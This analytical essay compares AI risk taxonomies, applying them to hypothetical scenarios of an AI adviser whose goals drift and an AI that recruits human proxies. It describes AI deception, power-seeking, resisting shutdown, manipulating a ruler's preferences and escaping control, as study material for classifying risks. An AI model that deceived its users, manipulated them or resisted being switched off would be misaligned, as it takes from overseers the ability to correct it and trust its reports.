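Goal drift concerns systems that start out with acceptable goals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a mechanism called intrinsification, in which a means to an AI's goal becomes a goal in itself, as people may come to want money even when they have nothing they want to buy. The ruler's adviser might do its job better when the ruler consults it often, and might eventually seek consultation for its own sake.

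This kind of drift requires a system that keeps adapting, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expect because developers will update their systems and replace them with new ones. They call this the most speculative part of their discussion but still include goal drift in their main scheme, whereas Google DeepMind defers it to later work. They also describe drift in whole groups of AI systems, where competition may favour some goals over others, so that form has a structural cause as well as an internal one.

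An unintended goal may not be a problem while people can stop the system. The third mechanism, power-seeking, removes that protection. Power helps a system achieve almost any goal, and so does staying switched on, even if the goal is only to fetch coffee. In the ruler scenario, the adviser has no formal power, but it gains influence every time the ruler signs something it drafted.

The last mechanism is deception. Volkswagen's engine software lowered emissions only during laboratory tests, and an AI might similarly behave well only while someone is checking. An AI can also deceive by omission. CICERO, which Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy, left out information about its plans when talking to supposed allies. The adviser's briefings could likewise mislead the ruler without containing a false sentence.

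One passage describes a scenario especially close to the ruler scenario. People gradually cede control to groups of AI systems, which start behaving in unintended ways only years or decades later, when it may be too late to take control back. The paper places this scenario under rogue AIs, but it also describes the handover of control under the AI race.

### The ruler scenario

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* does not discuss a ruler whose AI adviser's goals drift, so readers have to infer which of the four sources covers his case. An investigator might start from the cancelled elections and work backwards to their cause.

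The last event is the ruler's signature. If he had always planned to stay in power, he used an AI system to do harm, and the case is malicious use. If he had no such plan, malicious use fits as poorly as misuse did in Google DeepMind's scheme, and the investigator has to examine the earlier briefings and drafts. At that step, the cause is an AI system whose aims had drifted, which suggests the rogue AIs category.

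Going back further, the investigator would ask why nobody noticed. Perhaps officials stopped comparing the briefings with the reports they summarised. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a maintenance tag covered the lights showing that a valve was closed. They also say safe organisations encourage people to keep questioning what they see. A government that stopped encouraging this would have an organizational problem.

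The drift itself might also be organizational. Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the reward while training a model to write uplifting text, and overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text instead. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside class this as an accident, even though the training gave the model the opposite of the intended aim. They would presumably class a botched update to the ruler's adviser the same way.

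Finally, the investigator would ask why the ruler relied on the adviser. If he feared falling behind a rival government that was using AI to make decisions faster, the AI race contributed. If he relied on the adviser only because it was easier to deal with than his ministers, the link to the race is weak.

Each source can therefore supply a cause, and the label depends on what "closest" means. If it means closest in time, the answer is always the ruler's decision, because he signs every order. If it means the cause whose removal would most clearly have prevented the harm, the answer depends on whether he had always planned to stay. If he had, the cause is his ambition, and the label is the same under both readings. If his adviser gave him the idea, the cause is the adviser's drift, and the second reading puts the case under rogue AIs instead.

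The choice matters in practice because a remedy for one source can make another worse. To slow the race, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that general-purpose AI may eventually need direct public control. This would reduce a company's influence over the ruler, but it could give an ambitious ruler the AI adviser he wants. Elsewhere they call for democratic accountability and strong checks on whoever controls AI, but the ruler is dismantling those safeguards. They also recommend that humans stay in the loop on key decisions, but in this scenario a human already signs everything.

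### The proxy scenario

Hendrycks and colleagues say more about an AI that acts through people, which they place under rogue AIs. They write that such an AI could hire humans for physical work or as armed guards for its hardware. It could also form alliances with factions or states, for instance by offering a country that has fallen behind advanced weapons in return for protection. The category therefore includes cases involving paid workers and cases involving allies who presumably have some idea whom they are dealing with.

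The cause labels fit this case less neatly. If a knowing accomplice plugs the device into the machine, he performs the act nearest to the harm and intends the result, which suggests malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues also put people who deliberately release dangerous AI agents under malicious use, including some who act because they think AI should have rights. The label seems to depend on who began the cooperation, since someone who sets an AI free is a malicious user, but someone recruited by an AI that is already free is part of a rogue AI's plan, even if both people want the same thing and do the same work.

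A deceived courier is easier to classify. He acts last but intends no harm, so the nearest cause that could explain the harm is the AI's aim. The indifferent worker probably belongs in the same category, since he wants only his wages. His case may also have earlier causes, such as a marketplace that never checks who is hiring, perhaps because its competitors don't either.

The same ambiguity affects the AI's origin. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss ChaosGPT under malicious use. Its makers had removed GPT-4's safety filters and told it to "destroy humanity", though it got no further than research and tweets. But the paper's section on rogue AIs also discusses malicious people who build power-seeking AI. If someone like that had built the AI in the proxy scenario, its aims would be intended, which would change the scenario. A developer who gave it an ambitious goal and too little supervision,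 without foreseeing its plan, would still fall between the two sources.

### Chains of causes

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly acknowledge that several of the four sources can combine in one scenario. In one example, a race leads a company to spend less on security, its model leaks, and a malicious group uses it. In another, competition and poor safety practice lead researchers to mistake more capable AI for safer AI, and their company releases a system it cannot control. In a third, an arms race puts AI in charge of more weapons, which makes any loss of control over AI deadlier.

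This answers the objection well if the purpose is to find places to intervene, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside introduce their scheme as four sources "that warrant intervention". A government can regulate competition, require security audits and restrict access without deciding which matters most. The answer does not help someone who has to give the leaked model a single label, because the discussion contains no rule for choosing one.

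The ruler scenario also differs from these three examples because its AI gives a person a harmful intention he did not have before. The examples all begin with competition and end with a malicious person or an uncontrolled AI. Such a chain can be divided into stages, with separate labels for the leak and the attack. The ruler's signature is hard to divide this way because the adviser's aim and the ruler's wish both contribute to the same act. If the developers then train the adviser on the ruler's approval, his new wishes will also shape its next version.

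In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika had already criticised older methods of finding one "root cause" at the start of a chain, because these miss feedback loops and multiple causes. Looking for a proximate cause, at the other end of the chain, involves the same simplification.

Safety engineers have raised objections similar to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises Nancy Leveson's argument that explaining accidents as chains of events draws attention away from the wider system, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that many accidents happen when every part works as intended. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on Leveson's work in their advice to AI companies. Their remedies reflect her view of accidents better than their four labels do.

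### The later scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Two years later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) wrote about national security and instead sorted threats by who poses them: rival states, terrorists, or AI systems that have escaped control. They say that loss of control can come about structurally, intentionally or by accident, so three of the earlier kinds of cause are now routes to this one threat.

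This handles the proxy scenario better because the label no longer depends on the helpers' state of mind. The AI is out of control whether they are accomplices, have been deceived, or avoid asking questions. Some overlap remains if the accomplice is a terrorist with plans of his own. The ruler who had no plan to stay in power also fits reasonably well, as a structural loss of control, if his growing reliance on the adviser counts as losing control.

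The ambitious ruler fits this scheme less well than the earlier one, which had a place for him under top-down misuse. Other governments may see him as a rival, but to his own citizens he is neither a foreign state nor a terrorist. Later proposals about AI-enabled coups put cases like his in a separate category.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not claim its three threats are a complete taxonomy, and that the threats interact. He suggests three more general categories: people doing bad things on purpose, AI doing bad things that nobody intended, and locally good actions combining badly. These would restore the familiar split between misuse, misalignment and structural risk. They would also bring the ambitious ruler back in under the first category, and his drifting adviser would fall under the second at the same time.

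## Critch and Russell's decision tree of accountability

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside did not say which source to choose when a harm has several causes. Critch and Russell's *TASRA*, from the same year, sorts harms to society as a whole with a decision tree that always ends in one class. An investigator answers up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, in a fixed order, and stops at the first "no".

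| Question about the creators | Type if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a unified group of them? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Automated companies jointly slip out of human control |
| Did they expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test a filter leaks, and people reuse it |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
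| Did they intend the harm? | 4. Willful indifference | A company keeps a harmful product because it is profitable |
| Are they state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization | Someone alters delivery-drone software to carry explosives |
| (All five answers are yes) | 6. State weaponization | A state uses armed drones for mass killing |

The email assistant shows how the procedure works. A technology giant with over a billion users releases a tool that drafts replies and privately explains the reasons for them. The tool learns from which drafts people send, and nervous people send more of them, so it increasingly hints that the other person might be jealous or offended. After some years, much of the population has become anxious and secretive in writing. One company made the tool, and a company of that size would expect a major impact, but it did not foresee the harm. The third answer is therefore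 "no", which makes the case Type 3 without any need to ask about intent.

In the paper's story for Type 4, a company's automated testing system finds a way to gain users by causing problems between them that only the company's tools solve. Some employees object, but the company never finds it convenient to change a profitable strategy. An outside auditor cannot understand the system and finds no fault. The software behaves much like the email assistant in the Type 3 story, but this case is Type 4 because people at the company knew about the problems it was causing.

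### Why every case ends somewhere

The investigator answers up to five yes-or-no questions and stops at the first "no", so every case falls into exactly one of six types. When Critch announced the paper on a forum, he called the tree its most important figure and hoped it would make the case for finding risks by logically exhaustive argument.

Type 1 covers harms with no particular group of creators behind them. The tree needs this category because the other five types depend on what such a group expected or wanted. The first question identifies these cases before the others come up. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective here, and Type 1 is the type in their tree closest to structural risk.

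A drawback of the fixed order is that if a dozen unconnected firms each sell a product they know to be dangerous, the case is Type 1 and their knowledge is never considered. The questions also contain words of degree, such as "unified", "major" and "substantial". Every investigator who follows the tree will reach an answer, but two who agree on all the facts could reach different answers if, for example, they disagree on whether a ministry and its contractor form a unified group.

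The tree borrows only part of the fault tree method from safety engineering. Fault trees have two main kinds of junction. At an either/or junction, the branches are more specific descriptions of the same event. For example, a valve may be shut because its hardware failed, because someone shut it by mistake, or because testers shut it. At a both/and junction, the branches are causes that produce the event only together, as when a plant loses all its backup power because two generators and a battery have failed.

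*TASRA* uses only either/or junctions, and each of its six types is a narrower description of "AI harmed society". Mixed outcomes have a both/and form. For example, if a ruler had no plan to stay in power, elections disappear only if his AI adviser slants its briefings and he signs the orders. An analyst could extend the tree below Type 3 with a both/and junction for the adviser and the ruler. Critch and Russell stop earlier, which keeps the tree small and complete. Engineers, by contrast, usually trace the faults they find credible in detail, without claiming to have found them all.

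### The Corrupt Mediator

The story in *TASRA* closest to the ruler scenario is about Mediation.AI, a company whose software helps large institutions negotiate when they have too many messages to handle. Neighbouring governments start using the software to draft laws and treaties. The company has programmed it to learn strategies that keep people using it, on the assumption that a tool people use often is working well.

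The software settles one short-term dispute after another, which relieves the officials involved. Meanwhile, the agreements become so complicated that the governments can no longer manage foreign affairs without the software. Trade slowly declines, and no country can negotiate its way out alone. Wars become more frequent because governments have less reason to cooperate.

As in the ruler scenario, people in office approve the decisions and an AI shapes what they approve. Here, though, the software's aim doesn't drift, because it optimized the wrong measure of success from the start and only got better at it. It also needs no secret plan, since the officials reward it each time they return to it. Critch and Russell classify the case as Type 3 because the company meant well. The governments chose the software, depended on it and signed the treaties, but this doesn't affect the classification.

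Critch and Russell also suggest better mediation software as one remedy for Type 6, since hostile states would have less reason to fight if AI could help them reach agreements. They propose research on a simple online game in which one player knows the goal, another holds the controller, and an AI suggests messages between them. They also warn that an AI mediator could close a deal by proposing terms that are excellent for one side and terrible for the other, in a way the losing side can't recognise in advance. The officials in the Corrupt Mediator story similarly can't recognise the harm in advance, but in that case both sides lose.

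### The Production Web

In the main story for Type 1, competing firms sell software that recommends profitable decisions to managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that don't do the same fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another until they can operate without anyone outside their network. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Courts don't stop them, because the companies sell cheap and plentiful goods and are legally judged by how consumers fare. In the end the network uses up land, water and air that people need.

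Critch had told this story earlier, with several variations, in the 2021 forum post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one version the software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate to keep up instead of being bypassed. The result is always the same, because competition keeps pushing towards faster production whoever takes the next step. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person hurries to rejoin them, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's.

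Critch offered two explanations for the disaster, which he considered compatible. One is that many parties each played a significant role and none was the main cause. The other is that competitive pressure gradually pushed people out. A remedy based on the first would be to give every AI system a strong preference against sidelining humanity, and one based on the second would be to reduce the competitive pressure.

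Several readers replied under the post that the story was really about misalignment. They argued that a company's AI is failing to serve its owners in the ordinary sense if it keeps making decisions it knows are ruining the shareholders, and that better alignment of each system would prevent most of the danger. Critch answered that boards might cause the slippage themselves by cutting back their regular reviews of the AI because the reviews slowed the company down, while wishing that every other board would stop cutting back its own.

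Both sides of the exchange were describing the same mixed outcome, the Production Web. It is misalignment if outcomes are sorted by the AI's aims, and Type 1 if they are sorted by accountability, since no single group built the network. Choosing between these labels doesn't resolve the disagreement, which was about whether researchers would do more good by improving each system or by helping companies and governments reach agreements.

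### Racketeering and changed preferences

Under Type 3, *TASRA* discusses much more than what an AI system's creators expected. It starts with one person delegating work to one AI system, and describes how a system that learns from approval or use can go wrong. The system may deceive the user into thinking that it helps more than it does. It may also create new problems for the user so that he relies on it more, for instance by weakening his abilities or raising other people's expectations of him, which Critch and Russell call racketeering. The system also has a reason to stop him from switching it off, and it can use both deception and racketeering to do so.

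This describes the ruler's adviser rather well. Briefings that dwell on unrest make the ruler feel that he needs more briefings. If the adviser recommends officials who seldom object, the ruler loses the people who might have given him a second opinion. He would probably see all this as good service, just as the email assistant's users felt that it was supporting them through a tricky situation.

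Critch and Russell see a partial remedy in "assistance games". In this mathematical model, a person and an AI system share the goal of satisfying the person's preferences, but the AI has to learn those preferences from what the person does. The AI has little to gain from deceiving the person, because deception would spoil its evidence about what the person wants. The remedy can fail if designers specify the game wrongly.

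The simplest version also doesn't deal with an AI that changes the preferences it is supposed to learn. The ruler who had no plan to stay in power is an example. By the time he signs, he wants to postpone the elections, so an adviser that learned his preferences that day and followed them faithfully would draft the same order. Critch and Russell observe that some people might welcome a change in their core values and others would find it horrifying. They think limits on AI's influence over the human mind are necessary but hard to set, because people often use AI to get information.

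Critch and Russell count at least four players even when there is only one AI system: the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society. In one of their examples, a system helps with public policy. Their analysis therefore separates the AI adviser, its developer, the ruler and the voters, although the questions in the tree are only about the developer.

### The ruler scenario

Critch and Russell do not discuss a ruler whose adviser drifts, so the placements here are inferences. The first question is who built the adviser.

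| Who built the adviser | Where the questions stop | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A company that expected it to improve government | No substantial risk expected | 3 |
| A company that knew it slanted briefings and sold it anyway | Harm expected but not intended | 4 |
| A state agency that wanted a tool of repression | All five answers are yes | 6 |
| Many suppliers with nobody in charge | No unified group | 1 |

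In the first row, the company surely expected a major impact, since it was selling to a head of government. The outcome is Type 3 whether he already meant to stay in power and used the adviser to prepare his coup, or started out honest and got the idea from his briefings.

The second row differs only in what the company knew. Its testers might have noticed that earlier versions exaggerated unrest, or the company might have discovered the drift in the third year of the contract and said nothing. The Type 4 story in *TASRA* suggests that later knowledge counts, because employees in that story object while the system is already running. If so, the case would start as Type 3 and become Type 4 without any change in the adviser or the ruler.

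It is hard for outsiders to establish what a company expected. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks that large companies acknowledge with the risks that experts thought those companies were most responsible for addressing, and found no apparent relationship. It did not measure what the companies privately knew, but an investigator who relied on their public statements could easily mistake a company that kept quiet about a risk for one that did not foresee it, and so classify a Type 4 case as Type 3.

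The third row covers a ruler who owns the developer, which Google DeepMind's definitions did not. If he commissioned the adviser, he may count as one of its creators, and then his own intent matters. But state involvement affects the classification only at the last question. If the state's agency had wanted an honest adviser and nobody had expected the drift, the case would be Type 3, as it is for a company.

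Drift also complicates the third row. An adviser built to suppress the opposition might start pursuing another aim and persuade the ruler to purge the agency that built it. The agency intended to cause harm, but not to itself, so whether the case is still Type 6 depends on how closely the result has to match the intention.

The last row is perhaps the most realistic. One company trains the underlying model, volunteers adapt it, a contractor connects it to the ministries' reports, and each ministry adds its own instructions. Because they are not a unified group, the decision tree ends at its first question and classifies the outcome as Type 1, even if the contractor had noticed the slant and kept it to himself. For this type, Critch and Russell want institutions that can watch how systems from different companies interact, because no single company may be able to notice the harm. Here those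 institutions would have to be independent of the ruler.

*No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility spreads across teams, roles and levels of management until nobody in the organisation is answerable for an outcome. If a tester knew about the slant but the board did not, it is not obvious what "the company" expected.

The adviser could also fall under Type 2. In another story from *TASRA*, a chatbot helps people talk about stress and does well in a six-month trial. Its makers release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties start using it. The trial had not recruited groups of friends. When friends are all advised to get away from whatever causes them stress, they encourage one another, and many leave their jobs or colleges. A ruler might likewise adopt a free chatbot whose makers never expected it to advise a government.

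For Type 2, Critch and Russell suggest placing some features of society outside an AI system's permitted influence, so that it has to predict and avoid significant effects on them. This would help whoever built the adviser, and the timing of elections would be an obvious feature to protect. The adviser would need to learn enough about politics to predict that a slanted briefing in spring could lead to a postponed election in autumn, and Critch and Russell admit that this kind of learning may be very hard.

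### The proxy scenario

The AI in the proxy scenario has an aim that its developer did not intend. That leaves Types 1 to 4 and rules out Types 5 and 6, unless the developer meant to cause the harm in some other way.

The case would be Type 2 if the developer released the system as a small experiment and it began hiring people. It would be Type 3 if the developer expected the product to bring broad benefits, and Type 4 if managers released it even though testers had watched it recruit strangers. If separate firms supplied the model, the software that lets it act and the marketplace where it hires, an investigator could reasonably call the case Type 1.

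The classification then depends largely on which firms count as creators. If the marketplace is only somewhere the AI bought things, the developer is still the sole creator and its knowledge affects the classification, but if the marketplace is part of the technology, the creators are no longer a unified group and the developer's knowledge has no effect. A developer who knew of the danger would therefore prefer to count the marketplace as part of the technology.

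The decision tree classifies an outcome the same way whether the people helping the AI are complicit, deceived or indifferent. This makes it simpler than Google DeepMind's scheme, where a knowing accomplice could add misuse to misalignment. The tree can also be used to assign accountability in cases like Krook's example of a pyramid scheme, where criminal law may hold nobody liable. Under Types 2, 3 and 4, the developer is still accountable, because a group can be accountable for a technology without having committed a crime.

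The AI might also build or train other AI systems to do part of the work. *No One to Blame* lists this as one way chains of accountability become unstable. Someone applying the tree would have to decide whether to trace those systems back to the people who made the first AI or conclude that they have no unified human creators.

### Leaving out everyone except the creators

The tree gives a single answer for both scenarios, but only because it leaves out the ruler as a user, the AI's aims and the human helpers. The clearest problem is the case of the ambitious ruler, who buys an AI adviser from a well-meaning company and uses it to abolish elections. The tree classifies this as "worse than expected", which is true of the company but omits the ruler, who carried out the coup.

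Critch and Russell can reply that they wanted to identify who is accountable for a technology, and that its creators are usually the ones who can make it safer. Some recent evidence supports this. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The median expert rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for nearly all of the 24 risks. Users received at most a moderate rating. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals share false stories but the platforms are the best place to intervene.

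The survey only partly supports a decision tree about AI's creators. Its definition of responsibility combined the duty to address a risk, the ability to do so and causal influence over the harm, which is broader than blame after the event. The experts also assigned as much responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies as to developers. Their ratings would give the ruler moderate responsibility as a user of AI and high responsibility as the head of a government. *TASRA*'s questions cover him only if he helped create the adviser.

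*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that people usually hold the operator responsible when the tool is a simple one, such as a car or a gun. An adviser that only summarises reports is close to a simple tool, so people would naturally blame the ruler for what he does with the summaries. The paper argues that with autonomous agents, responsibility may become so diffuse that it loses its force, and suggests that giving an agent legal personhood might sometimes help manage the risk. In the proxy scenario, legal personhood would make the AI itself an accountable party, which none of the five questions allows for.

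*TASRA* applies Type 5 more loosely in its text than in its decision tree. The tree limits the type to creators who intend harm, but the text mostly discusses how to keep people from altering someone else's software. Its main technical proposal is program obfuscation, which would scramble a program so that users can run it but can't remove its safety checks. Perhaps whoever alters a system counts as one of its creators. If so, a ruler's intent would affect the classification if he had his engineers retrain a company's AI adviser to favour a coup, but not if he only typed requests to it.

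Adding a question about whether the user intended harm would put the two rulers in different types. Asking it in every case would turn six types into twelve, and also asking whether the AI had unintended aims would make 24. Every outcome would still fit exactly one type, but the scheme would soon be too large to remember.

By Critch and Russell's own standard, a taxonomy needs more than completeness to be useful. Type 1 is useful because it draws attention to disasters that a search for one bad actor would miss. Type 3 is less useful because it groups the honest ruler with the ambitious one, although their cases need different remedies.

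### What Yampolskiy's grid keeps

Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy for presuming a unified intention. His two stages and four causes combine into eight pathways, two of them "on purpose" and two "by mistake". These two causes make most sense if somebody had a purpose that they carried out or failed to achieve, but the many companies behind the Production Web had no common purpose.

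The criticism is mostly fair. Yampolskiy does mention that a group of AI systems can become dangerous even if each is safe alone. But he puts this under systems that change independently after release, which attributes the danger to the AIs and leaves out the companies that deployed them. He also worried most about AI that somebody had made malevolent on purpose, which he thought was the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against.

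His treatment of states shows another weakness in relying on intention. He writes that an AI the Islamic State built correctly to enforce its law would seem malevolent in the West, and that a Western AI built to enforce liberal democracy would seem malevolent to the Islamic State. He lists both under mistakes made before release, although neither builder made a mistake by its own standards. Critch and Russell's Type 6 fits a deliberate tool of repression better, provided the investigator doesn't accept the builder's view of what counts as harm.

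The grid has cells for parties that the tree leaves out. Users who give an AI dangerous orders or feed it false information count as deliberate causes after release, so the ambitious ruler belongs in that cell. His adviser's drift would be a mistake after release if faulty updates caused it, and an independent change if it came from the adviser's own development. One scenario can therefore fall into two or three of the eight cells, and Yampolskiy's rule of choosing the most likely one doesn't help much when all of them occurred.

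Yampolskiy counts it as a deliberate cause when hackers or campaigners for machine rights help an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory. Someone who knowingly helps the AI in the proxy scenario could fit this category. If the AI deceived a courier into helping, only the AI's own aims would be left to classify.

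## The MIT AI Risk Repository's labels for cause

Slattery and colleagues started from Yampolskiy's grid when they built the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but replaced the grid's cells with separate labels. Each risk gets one label for the entity that caused it, one for intent, one for timing and one for subject, such as privacy or weapons. Every risk gets a label for intent, even if that label is "other", whereas an investigator who follows Critch and Russell's decision tree may stop before reaching the question about intent.

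### Building the database

The team searched for frameworks in April 2024, using software that used their earlier choices to select which abstracts to show next. Together with reference lists and expert suggestions, the search produced 43 suitable documents. The first public version, released that August, held about 770 risks. Three updates have since brought it to its present size, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the latest. The project's page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still listed 74 frameworks in June 2026.

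A "risk" in the repository is a category or subcategory from an existing framework, together with its description. Slattery and colleagues labelled 1,480 of the 1,725 risks for cause. Most of the others had too little information or did not describe a risk, such as a heading that read only "Governance - Regulation".

| Question | Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 38% |
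| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes it | 42% |
| | Other | It arises from human-AI interaction, or the cause is unclear | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | It is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
| | Other | The description leaves the intent unclear | 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment | It occurs before the AI is in use | 13% |
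| | After deployment | It occurs once the AI is in use | 62% |
| | Other | It occurs in both periods, or at no clear time | 25% |

The most common combination of labels, at 18% of risks, is human, intentional and after deployment, which is roughly ordinary misuse. The next most common, at 14%, is AI, unintentional and after deployment, which is close to the older idea of an accident. Only 5% of risks have the labels AI, intentional and after deployment, where one would expect to find an AI that knowingly works against people.

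### What "other" means

The entity label "other" covers two quite different groups of risks. Some arise from human-AI interaction and not from either alone, while others have an ambiguous or missing cause. The paper's example of an ambiguous cause is a warning that the complex software used to develop language models could threaten the finished models, with no indication of who or what would exploit it. The label also covers causes that are neither human nor AI, such as aliens, which one framework apparently mentioned.

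If a risk fits more than one label for the same question, the coder chooses "other". For example, a risk that could be either deliberate or accidental gets "other" for intent. A risk whose description never mentions intent also gets "other".

The 20% share for entity is therefore not a count of mixed outcomes, because it includes vague entries and can leave out mixed outcomes that the original authors blamed on one party. Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its original authors presented it, looking for the main cause in their account. They note that the frameworks rarely had a theory of how human and AI decisions interact.

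An early draft of the scheme would have made mixed cases easier to count. Its labels were "internal" (the AI itself), "external", "both" and "unclear", and its example of "both" was an AI that starts improving itself after someone programs it to seek independence. After a first round of coding, the team replaced these labels with "AI", "human", "other" and "ambiguous", because coders found it hard to say how far a "cause" extended. After a second round, they merged "other" and "ambiguous", since most clearly described risks fitted either "AI" or "human". The merger made coding simpler, but readers now have to reread the entries to separate the mixed cases from the vague ones.

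The paper reports little about disagreements between coders, because few could arise when a single person labelled each risk. Three authors did the coding and discussed risks with the team "where relevant". Two people did screen documents independently, agreeing on 21 of 23 in a trial, but they were deciding which documents to include. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would assign the same labels to new risks, and the authors call for such a test. I think outsiders probably would for a clear case of fraud, but I would not count on it for a ruler and his adviser.

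### Two familiar frameworks in the database

The published tables combine the labels for all the entries from each framework. In 58 of the 74 documents, at least one risk has "other" as its entity. In Critch and Russell's *TASRA* and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, coders attributed every risk they labelled to humans or to AI.

That is surprising for *TASRA*, since its Production Web results from decisions by both companies and their software. This may be because the team extracted categories and their descriptions, so a story that illustrates a category need not have affected its label.

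The subject labels also classify some risks very differently from the papers they came from. Slattery and colleagues sort risks by subject into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Their supplement cites *TASRA* for lab leaks and addictive products under "lack of capability or robustness", on the grounds that designers can forget safeguards against unintended uses. But an addictive product does not really lack capability. The supplement cites *TASRA* again under "competitive dynamics", for developers who pursue profit while their products cause pollution or mental illness. That resembles Critch and Russell's willful indifference, but the new label describes the market rather than what the company knew.

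The supplement takes from Hendrycks and colleagues the danger that governments could use centralised AI for censorship and oppression. It lists this danger under "power centralization", a subdomain of socioeconomic harm, whereas they had put concentrated power under malicious use. It lists goal drift, another risk they describe, under "AI pursuing its own goals", which is much closer to their own classification.

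### Labelling the scenarios one step at a time

Slattery and colleagues do not discuss the ruler or the proxy scenario, so the labels in this table are inferences from their definitions.

| Step | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser's aims drift | AI | Unintentional | After deployment |
| The adviser slants its briefings | AI | Intentional, if it expects the effect | After deployment |
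| The ruler postpones the elections | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| An AI acquires an unintended aim in training | AI | Unintentional | Before deployment |
| The AI recruits and instructs people | AI | Intentional | After deployment |
| An accomplice carries out a step | Human | Intentional | After deployment |
| A deceived courier carries out a step | Human | Unintentional | After deployment |
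| An indifferent worker carries out a step | Human | Other | After deployment |

Even the first row is open to argument. If the drift came from a careless update, the entity could be "human", because the definition of human causes includes choosing poor training data. If it came from the ruler rewarding advice he liked, "other" fits better. The timing is also uncertain, because each update goes through training before the ruler uses it, but the adviser has been in his office for years. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that developers now often retrain and update systems continuously, which blurs the line between before and after deployment.

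The intent label also does not record whose goal matters. When the team first translated Yampolskiy's categories into labels, it counted dangers that an AI developed independently as unintentional. In the finished database, 51% of the risks under "AI pursuing its own goals" are labeled AI and intentional. Both readings make sense, because if an AI takes control of a power station to protect itself, the AI expected this but its developers did not. Google DeepMind's definitions avoid this ambiguity by specifying the developer's intent.

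Still, the labels avoid a problem that the earlier frameworks had with the proxy scenario, because no one has to decide whether an accomplice turns misalignment into misuse. The AI's step keeps the same labels whoever helps it, and the helper's state of mind affects only the labels for the helper's step. The worker who avoids asking questions is still hard to label. He neither clearly expects the harm nor is clearly surprised by it, so his intent falls under "other", which does little to describe it.

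All of this depends on labelling the steps separately. The repository gives each risk one set of labels, so an entry that described the whole ruler scenario would probably get "other" for entity, "other" for intent and "after deployment" for timing. About 4% of the coded risks have that combination, including some that were just vaguely described. An entry that described only part of the scenario would get clearer labels. The same events could be described as "Leaders may use AI advisers to cancel elections", which would be labelled human and intentional, or as "AI advisers may manipulate leaders into cancelling elections", which would be labelled AI and intentional.

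#### Order and influence

Suppose the ruler decides to postpone the elections and then tells his AI adviser to write briefings that will frighten his ministers into agreeing. The ruler's step is labelled human and intentional, and the adviser's is labelled AI and intentional. If the adviser instead frightens the ruler into postponing the elections, the two steps get the same labels, even though the adviser is now influencing the ruler. If the whole case gets only one set of labels, both versions are labelled "other".

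Numbering the steps would separate these two cases, but it would not show whether a ruler got the idea of staying from his briefings or had always planned to stay. In either case, he read slanted briefings and then signed. To record whether the briefings changed his decision, an investigator would need to link the two steps as well as label each one.

Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), added to the MIT AI Risk Repository in December 2025, partly addresses this. According to the repository, the framework characterises each risk by seven attributes, including entity and intent, and models the pathway by which the risk leads to harm. Its six examples include both sudden and gradual loss of control. The repository's own entries have no field for a pathway. Slattery and colleagues list this as a limitation, saying that many risks emerge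 from human-AI interaction and that their scheme simplifies that interaction.

### Three subjects for the ruler scenario

A coder would also have to classify the ruler scenario by subject, and three subdomains could fit. For each subdomain, the table gives the share of risks that coders attributed to each entity.

| Subdomain | Human | AI | Other | What it would emphasise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 69% | 6% | 25% | The ruler stays in office and his rivals lose their chance to replace him |
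| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% | He hands his judgement to the adviser |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 8% | 74% | 18% | The adviser's aims have drifted |

Power centralization fits the result best. Its longer description includes a totalitarian regime that would be very hard to dismantle once AI is built into it. The category fits the ambitious ruler especially well, but its description doesn't cover the adviser's drift.

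The "loss of human agency" subdomain covers both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI reducing human control. Half its entries have "other" as their entity, the highest share of any subdomain, so existing frameworks seem to leave the cause mixed or unclear most often here. The longer description is mostly about personal choices, such as what to eat or which career to pursue, and about organisations that automate to stay competitive. A head of government could also fit, though the description doesn't appear to have been written with that case in mind. This subdomain would be the best place for the version of the case without drift, in which the leader defers to AI a little more each year.

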